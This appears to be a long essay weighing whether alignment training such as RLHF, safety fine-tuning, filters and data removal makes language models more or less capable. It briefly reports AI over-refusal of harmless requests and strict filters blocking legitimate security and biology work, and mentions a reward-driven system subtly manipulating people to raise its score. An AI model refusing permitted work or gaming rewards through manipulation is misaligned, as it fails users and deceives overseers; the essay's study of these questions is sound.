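In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a good prompt. This doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more or could solve harder problems, because a much weaker model can beat one that doesn't attempt the task. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, while the largest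 InstructGPT model wrote about the frog.

The "carefully written prompt" was the winning entry in a competition between two of the researchers, who each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 more likely to follow instructions. This prompt cut InstructGPT's advantage from nearly six to one to about two and a half to one. Much of the original advantage, then, came from GPT-3 lacking a clear indication of what the user wanted.

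A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the preference was not limited to the original 40 people. The researchers also worried that their test prompts favoured InstructGPT, since people had written them for a model that follows instructions. They repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

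InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. These results are consistent with a model that had become better at following instructions.

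### The benchmark losses and the repair

InstructGPT models trained with plain RLHF had an alignment tax on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. While one part of the training signal rewarded answers that people would like, another rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, as GPT-3 had done from the start. In the formula above, this adds a third term:

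γ · log π_RL(x), averaged over samples x of the original text

Here γ sets how much the old task counts. Including that task recovered much of the lost performance on every test, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty instead worked less well, because it greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

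The repair was partial, and the final model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it did not "have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities" as measured by academic tests. The paper's results support a weaker claim, that the compromise was small and that a simple change made it smaller.

### How little computing it took

Ouyang and colleagues measure the computation used in training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations per second. The initial training of the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and training the final model with reinforcement learning took 60.

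(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 1.8%

The supervised stage alone comes to 0.13%. These figures leave out wages, which is one reason Leike's guess for the whole project was much higher, at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost.

OpenAI concluded from this that, for the tasks its customers cared about, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. This is an example of alignment work paying for itself, at least at 2022 prices and when measured by customers' preferences.

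OpenAI also argued that so little extra training could teach the model only a limited amount, and that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Researchers call this elicitation. The computing share does not prove the point by itself, since a small amount of training can sometimes teach a new skill, but it fits well with how much one hour of prompt-writing achieved. It also fits the model's behaviour on computer code, which formed a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT answered questions about code fairly reliably. GPT-3 could answer them too, but did so only about half the time in the example the researchers published.

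### Was ChatGPT the same model as before?

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, Rosenblatt (2025) said it succeeded because RLHF had taught AI to follow instructions. Rosenblatt described ChatGPT as "the same underlying model as before" but said it had suddenly become useful.

The sequence of models that OpenAI released looks different:

| Model | Public release | Base model | Post-training | How people used it |
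|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Through developers' tools, at first with a waiting list |
| text-davinci-001 | Before 2022's newer models | GPT-3 | Supervised | Developers' tools |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Developers' tools |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | Developers' tools |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, then RLHF | Free chat website |

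The statement is wrong if "before" refers to GPT-3, because the underlying model had changed. OpenAI (2022) said it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022), so its data was also more recent than GPT-3's.

If "before" refers to earlier models in the GPT-3.5 series, the statement is closer to the truth, but then there was no sudden change from useless to useful. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 for at least eight months, and it usually attempted what they told it to do. Some people who worked with these models daily thought the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002 and that text-davinci-003 was a much smaller step.

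OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF as the InstructGPT paper describes it. Its index of models listed both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had trained them to imitate human-written answers and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI mentioned that the version on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one in the research. Scale AI, a data company, made the same distinction that November in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, calling text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model" in contrast to its predecessor.

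This weakens the case for RLHF more than the case for alignment research. The labelers, the ratings and the idea of training a model on what people approve of came from the same alignment project as RLHF. Some researchers count training on top-rated answers as a simple form of reinforcement learning. An advocate could fairly say that OpenAI's alignment team made GPT-3.5 useful in early 2022, mostly with methods simpler than RLHF.

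### How far do examples alone go?

A better base model alone would not have made ChatGPT useful. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 base model from Meta that is far stronger than GPT-3. When given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it correctly adds George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Nobody would want to use it as an assistant. Some post-training was therefore necessary, but how much of it had to be RLHF is an open question.

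Google's FLAN and the open research project behind T0 both trained language models on large collections of academic tasks written as instructions, without needing human rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this kind consistently found that the training helped models with tasks they had not been trained on. It worked less well on requests from OpenAI's customers. On these, GPT-3 after FLAN or T0 training was about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and slightly worse than GPT-3 after supervised training on OpenAI's own examples. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the data, which consisted of academic tasks that are easy to mark automatically, while customers mostly asked for open-ended writing.

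The remaining possible explanation is training on the right kind of examples. *LIMA* (2023), a paper from Meta and several universities, fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges found the model's answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. The comparison with text-davinci-003 is imperfect because the two models had different base models, but the results show that a strong base model needs surprisingly few examples to become a decent assistant.

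The InstructGPT paper still has the cleanest measurement of what RLHF adds. Labelers preferred GPT-3 with RLHF to the same model with supervised training alone 73% of the time. That is a substantial gain, but the RLHF version was also trained on labelers' rankings for 33,000 prompts. The gap might have been smaller if OpenAI had paid the labelers to spend their ranking time writing more examples for supervised training.

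There are two reasons to expect some gap even with equal effort. A person can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one, which was part of the original argument for learning from comparisons. OpenAI gave the other reason when it launched ChatGPT, saying that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, whereas a written example reflects what its human writer knows. If the writer confidently states a fact that the model never learned, the example trains the model to assert things it doesn't know.

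RLHF had side effects. Trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked comprehensive, so ChatGPT was often wordy. OpenAI also noted that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that making the model more cautious caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

Average preference may understate RLHF's value to a company about to release a chatbot to the public, because a method that changes the typical answer only slightly could still remove many of the worst ones. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with a few appalling replies. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but they could not see the training process. If they were right, supervised training had produced a capable chatbot that was a commercial liability.

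### The chat window and the price

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in the same week. Both used RLHF and came from the GPT-3.5 series. AIwire described text-davinci-003 as the basis of ChatGPT, though OpenAI said only that they belonged to the same series. Text-davinci-003 was a paid service for developers, while ChatGPT was a free website where anyone could type a question and then a follow-up.

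ChatGPT became famous, but text-davinci-003 did not. GPT-3 took two years to reach a million users, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022), while ChatGPT reached a million in five days and 100 million in two months. This comparison exaggerates the change in quality, because OpenAI kept people on a waiting list for GPT-3 for much of those two years. Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 is more informative, because they had roughly the same base model and training method and differed mostly in ChatGPT's conversation format and free access.

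OpenAI did train the model for the chat format. Its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the older InstructGPT data. This taught the model to handle follow-up questions and admit mistakes. But training a model to imitate written conversations is supervised fine-tuning, which a company could think of without a theory of alignment.

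Lambert writes that RLHF "enabled the massive success" of ChatGPT. The same introduction describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability. These statements are compatible. Millions of people were using a language model for the first time, and the style of its answers may have mattered to them as much as their content. RLHF could have been important to the product without creating the abilities that impressed people.

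My own ranking would be a guess, and so is everyone else's, but some of the order seems clear. → 

ChatGPT needed both the newer base model and some form of post-training. Free access through a chat window made a good model hugely popular, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a good assistant noticeably better. The people closest to the work disagree about how much RLHF contributed. Paul Christiano thinks supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, while Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

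### Would companies have developed RLHF anyway?

Even if RLHF deserves much of the credit for making ChatGPT useful, alignment research deserves that credit only if nobody else would soon have done the same work.

There are good reasons to think that somebody would have trained language models with human feedback even without safety researchers. The basic idea of learning from human feedback was at least five years old when Christiano and colleagues took it up. By 2019, other researchers had used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and summarisation, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. Any company selling a language model would also have noticed that customers wanted it to follow instructions. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and was the lead author of the PPO paper. He might well have tried reinforcement learning on language models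 without prompting from safety researchers.

The evidence on the other side is that only a small circle of researchers seriously tried to train general assistants with RLHF in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had a system, but former OpenAI employees had founded the company. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human preferences in 2022, and one of the senior researchers was Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI. This suggests that RLHF was not an obvious commercial opportunity, at least to companies without a safety team.

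Alignment researchers probably brought RLHF forward by about a year or two. Without them, commercial developers would probably have begun with cruder methods, such as training on top-rated answers, and moved to RLHF as the models improved and the remaining faults became more expensive. This supports a modest form of the adoption claim, since safety researchers developed a method that the whole industry then adopted, though others could probably have developed it too.

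### The trillions of dollars

Rosenblatt gives no calculation for the trillions of dollars that the op-ed credits to RLHF. Companies connected with AI have gained trillions of dollars in market value. Fortune has described Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI companies use, as a nearly $5 trillion company. But share prices reflect the combined value of chips, data centres, base models and expectations about future products, so they can't be used to isolate the contribution of RLHF.

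Credit is hard to divide partly because the ingredients depend on one another. Suppose a base model alone would earn $10 billion, post-training without a base model would earn nothing, and the two together earn $100 billion. Removing post-training would lose $90 billion, and removing the base model would lose all $100 billion. Crediting each with what would be lost without it therefore assigns $190 billion in credit for a product that earns $100 billion. Chip designers could claim credit in the same way, which would raise the total further.

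If companies would have developed RLHF later anyway, alignment research should get credit only for the value RLHF added in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is worth $500 billion a year, that a fifth of this depends on RLHF, and that alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by one year. Their contribution is then $100 billion. Reaching $2 trillion with the same annual figure would mean crediting RLHF with all of AI's value and assuming that others would have developed it four years later.

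Even $100 billion would be a very large return on a project that employed a few dozen contractors and used less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute. Advocates would have a strong argument if they could show how they arrived at a number that large.

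## Does alignment training make models more or less capable?

Training a model to be helpful makes it much more useful but adds little knowledge. Training it to refuse dangerous requests often lowers its performance somewhat, and crude training can lower it a lot. Most of the evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training.

### The early measurements

The result that advocates quote most often comes from a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained assistants ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's models. Some hired workers asked the models for help and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that the researchers could train the models to avoid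 such answers.

The researchers then compared the assistants with their base models on seven standard tests of general knowledge, school science, trivia and common sense. The small models scored worse after RLHF, and Bai and colleagues called these alignment taxes "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than their base models when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained a few solved examples. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises capability in large models.

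The solved examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires, without teaching it any science. If they are enough to remove RLHF's advantage, RLHF probably taught the large models mainly to respond to questions in the right way. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which mostly requires recalling facts.

Bai and colleagues found a similar result in programming when they applied RLHF to models already given extra training on Python. Although the human feedback contained almost no code, the large models wrote more correct programs afterwards. But a base model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version, and RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt included buggy code.

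It is also unclear how much of the small models' loss was due to their size. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the training conversations came mostly from 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited large models better. They had also found that their multiple-choice format tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. Still, they were right to warn that experiments on small models can give the wrong idea of how alignment training will affect a large model's capabilities. An earlier Anthropic study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had likewise found that modest alignment measures did not hurt large models.

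The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a similar comparison on a much stronger model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams before and after RLHF. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, but the average barely changed, from 73.7% before to 74.0% after. This is good evidence against a large alignment tax and equally good evidence against a large capability gain, at least on exams.

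RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy are right. GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated on a sample of general-knowledge questions, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. This is a loss for anyone who needs to know when to distrust an answer. Some of it can be recovered by asking the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its internal probabilities.

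RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The base model had scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI noted that it had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions.

### Bringing out what the model already knows

People strongly prefer an assistant to a base model, yet post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. Elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has, explains both results. After post-training, a model that has read thousands of pages about anaemia will list the symptoms when a user asks, even though post-training taught it no medicine. A multiple-choice exam shows little of this change because the exam's format is already enough to get the base model to answer.

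Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, write that language models usually learn most of their capabilities in initial training, and that the alignment stage only elicits and streamlines them.

The distinction matters little to customers, who can't benefit from an ability nobody can use, but it matters more to a developer deciding where to spend money. Elicitation stops helping once a model reliably does everything it can. Elicitation also has cheap substitutes, as the well-prompted base model in the programming experiment shows.

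### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Elicitation was easy to accept as an explanation when post-training used less than 2% of the computing, as it did for InstructGPT. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model only for correct answers and doesn't require people to give their preferences. It produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

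In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about what this training does. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. This measure is known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

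pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts looks incapable if it gets one try, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries. In that sense the model already had the ability, and training that raises its success rate to 80% only makes it reliable.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one Llama base model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

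The same training can improve a model's average score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With a hundred attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

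To check whether a model with hundreds of attempts was sometimes reaching the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in one set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found an exception to the limit, which is that distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, could teach the weaker model to solve problems that were previously out of its reach.

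Several later experiments support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer training run they had planned because of this result, though they cautioned that 30 problems is a small sample and that other training recipes might do better. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), earlier studies had found that base models already backtrack and check their own work, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so.

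There is also evidence on the other side. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to act as a research agent, and its best result from two attempts was better than the original model's best from sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to compare training that only made a model's most likely answers more likely with training that rewarded correct answers. The first method was unstable and gave limited gains, while rewarding correct answers gave much larger ones. So reinforcement learning does more than reinforce the answers a model already favors, although the original model might still have been able to produce the correct answers.

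The most direct evidence for new abilities comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which controlled what the base model was likely to do before reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning could teach behaviour the base model almost never showed, if the reward was accurate and gave frequent feedback along the way. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the extra 2,000 steps of training also raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%, and the researchers thought some of the gain came from a modest improvement in reasoning.

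Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that both sides are right about different base models. If a model can already produce full solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, the training has to teach it to do so. If it lacks one of the skills, it has to learn that skill first. Qu has tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it would explain why careful experiments keep producing conflicting results.

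Either answer limits what advocates can claim. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, alignment training can make a given base model worth much more, but it can't replace building a better one. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the possible gains are larger, but the clearest examples come from rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, which any company would want to do even if it didn't care about alignment. Advocates could still argue that this training grew out of RLHF, but that would be evidence for the adoption claim, not for the claim that aligning a model makes it more capable.

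### The safety tax on reasoning models

The training discussed so far makes models more helpful or more accurate. Safety training in the narrower sense teaches a model what not to do, and its measured effects on capability are less encouraging.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had trained from a Qwen model. They used 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, in two versions. In the first, SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before declining. In the second, DirectRefusal, its entire reasoning is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" They tested the resulting models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a broader set of mathematics problems, and measured how often they gave harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

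| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but left it less capable than it was before reasoning training. On the 30-problem competition mathematics test, the score fell from 12 correct to 4. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but the model was still almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer as the original Qwen model.

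The larger loss is better attributed to one crude training recipe than to safety training in general. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and repeatedly showed the model the same one-sentence thought, with no ordinary problems mixed in. The model may simply have learned to stop thinking early. OpenAI had reduced InstructGPT's losses by mixing in some of the original training text, but Huang and colleagues tried nothing similar. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning at this stage for its R1 model while continuing to train its reasoning. Huang and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to that method.

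Their results for two other reasoning models show that the loss in capability is hard to predict. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science questions after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same questions, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

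The first two rows of the table matter for the parity claim because they show that training the Qwen model to reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, although nobody had set out to make it less safe. The more capable model then needed additional safety work to get back to 17%, and SafeChain was not enough.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which also covers work by Lin and colleagues on losses from RLHF, concluded that such methods help but a slight loss remains.

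One of the newest methods, *SAVeR²* (2026), picks safety examples of moderate difficulty and trains the model on them with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a computer can check. *SAVeR²* measures the tax by subtraction, as Sun and colleagues do, but counts any gain in reasoning as a tax of zero. AE Studio would call such a gain a negative tax. The definition reflects these researchers' goal of making models safer without reducing their general ability. Few of them expect safety training to improve reasoning.

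### Refusals

Refusals can make a model less useful even when its abilities are intact. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes because it could not help people obtain harmful products. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes this as over-refusal, a fault that OpenAI then corrected. The company used GPT-4 to classify answers according to written rules, and rewarded the model both for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. The later version named some places to look and included a health warning. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, so OpenAI had reduced both kinds of mistake in the same project.

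Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict as training goals. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments did much worse than chance at recognising harmless answers. Those trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at recognising helpful ones. This makes sense, because a refusal is the best answer to a request for bomb-making instructions but the worst answer to a harmless request. Larger models were better at learning both goals. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest.

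### Filters

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate programs that check each request for dangerous topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately made the filters strict and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

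When the filters flagged a question, outside developers who built on Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the switch to Opus 4.8. How much the filters lower Fable 5's scores therefore depends heavily on how testers count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows this with results from several independent testers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.2%, the second-best result on that test, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. It fell to 55.6%, in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure.

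The gap means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 37% of the questions in Fable 5's place. On this test, users lose very little when they get the substitute but a great deal when they get refusals. The filters hardly mattered outside the flagged subjects. Vals AI's overall index, which covers a range of economically useful work, fell from 75.1% to 74.9% when refusals counted as failures.

Longer tasks gave the filters more chances to intervene. On Agents' Last Exam, in which AI agents carry out long projects, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The success rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on the tasks where the filters intervened. The two groups contained different tasks, so the filters may not be responsible for the whole difference.

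In cybersecurity the loss is intentional. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its filters kept passing them to Opus 4.8. Anyone doing legitimate security research with Fable 5 therefore lost most of the benefit of the new model. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that biologists faced a similar problem, since the filters also blocked questions about laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms.

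A filter does not make the model itself less capable. In sessions that never triggered one, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The filters reduce performance almost entirely for people who work near dangerous subjects, and Anthropic can lessen this effect by making the filters more accurate. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest version, still switches models automatically when a filter is triggered.

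### Removing dangerous training data

Filters are of little use for an open-weight model because anyone can download it and run it without them. The developer has to change the model itself before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

Moonshot also measured the effect, which developers seldom do. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from reinforcement learning and from the general training that follows the initial stage, but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, along with the source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to make the software run code the model chose, within three attempts.

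Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version succeeded on 81% of these tasks, which involve exploiting known flaws, while a version trained without the data removal succeeded on 90.5%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded on only 33.3%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since then, and the released version is still very capable at hacking.

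That improvement also shows how much post-training can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with much more computing used for reinforcement learning. Three attempts per task are too few to tell whether the training added new hacking ability or brought out what K3 already had, though the difference doesn't matter in practice to someone defending a computer network.

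Whether the 9.5 points count as a tax depends on the user. Someone who wants help with ordinary programming has lost little that matters commercially. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It might have scored slightly higher with the security data included, but Maier and Constantin report results with and without that data only for hacking. Security teams that use open models to find flaws in their own old code have lost capability they wanted.

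Other developers have taken the same precaution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training data excluded exploit collections, malware code and practical instructions for attacks, and which was also trained to refuse requests for such material. It rates the model's ability to attack systems on its own as competent but clearly limited. Without a version trained on the excluded material, there is no way to tell how much of that limit comes from the missing data.

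The measurements below cover different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Effect on performance | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, small models (2022) | Worse | Average of seven knowledge and common-sense tests |
| The same, 13 and 52 billion parameters (2022) | Better without solved examples, unchanged with them | The same seven tests |
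| RLHF on GPT-4 (2023) | 73.7% → 74.0% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| Post-training on GPT-4 (2023) | Significantly worse | Calibration on general-knowledge questions |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems (2025) | Better with one attempt, worse with many | Mathematics problems solved by 7- to 32-billion-parameter models |
| Fine-tuning on reasoned refusals (2025) | 63.4% → 56.3% | Three reasoning tests, 32-billion-parameter model |
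| Fine-tuning on one-sentence refusals (2025) | 63.4% → 32.5% | The same three tests and model |
| Filters on Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 as substitute (2026) | Reduced to about the level of Opus 4.8 | Cybersecurity tasks |
| Filters on Claude Fable 5, refusals instead of a substitute (2026) | 93.2% → 55.6% | Graduate-level science questions |
| Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 90.5% → 81% | Exploiting known flaws in real software |

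## Do the other examples that advocates give hold up?

RLHF is the leading example of alignment research that also improves capability. AE Studio also cites a training method called process supervision, a list of ten papers, and a technique of its own. A convincing example must show that the same change made a model both safer and more capable, but most of these show only one of the two.

### How process supervision works

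A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. The model gets full credit under outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer. Process supervision rewards each step, so the model loses credit for crossing out the sixes.

The safety worry is that a system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that subtly manipulates people to improve some measure of success. People might catch this more easily if they can follow the system's reasoning.

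Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems and counted both wrong final answers and hidden errors, meaning correct answers with at least one faulty step. Models trained on people's worked solutions got 14.8% of final answers wrong, nearly the same as the 16.6% for models trained on final answers alone. Hidden errors differed more. The best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on step-by-step feedback.

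These percentages are rough, because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% would be about 2% if both checkers had to spot an error for it to count, and about 23% if one was enough. Unexpectedly, a reward model trained only on final answers learned to score steps much as people did, and reinforcement learning with that model cut hidden errors to 5.5%. Still, if fewer hidden errors count as safety, step-by-step feedback improved safety without reducing accuracy, though it required writing the solutions and labelling the steps.

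### OpenAI's negative alignment tax

OpenAI went further in May 2023 and reported that process supervision also produced more correct answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) started from GPT-4's base model and had it write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To use the labellers' time well, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly.

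The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Its score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 scores 0.84. If the middle step looks doubtful and gets 0.20, the solution scores 0.19.

For the main test, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems and let the reward model pick one. They compared its picks with those of a reward model trained on final answers, and with the most common answer. They also tested it on recent American school exams (AP) and mathematics competitions (AMC), which were too new to be in the model's training data.

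| Test | Reward model trained on steps | Reward model trained on final answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus, 45 questions | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
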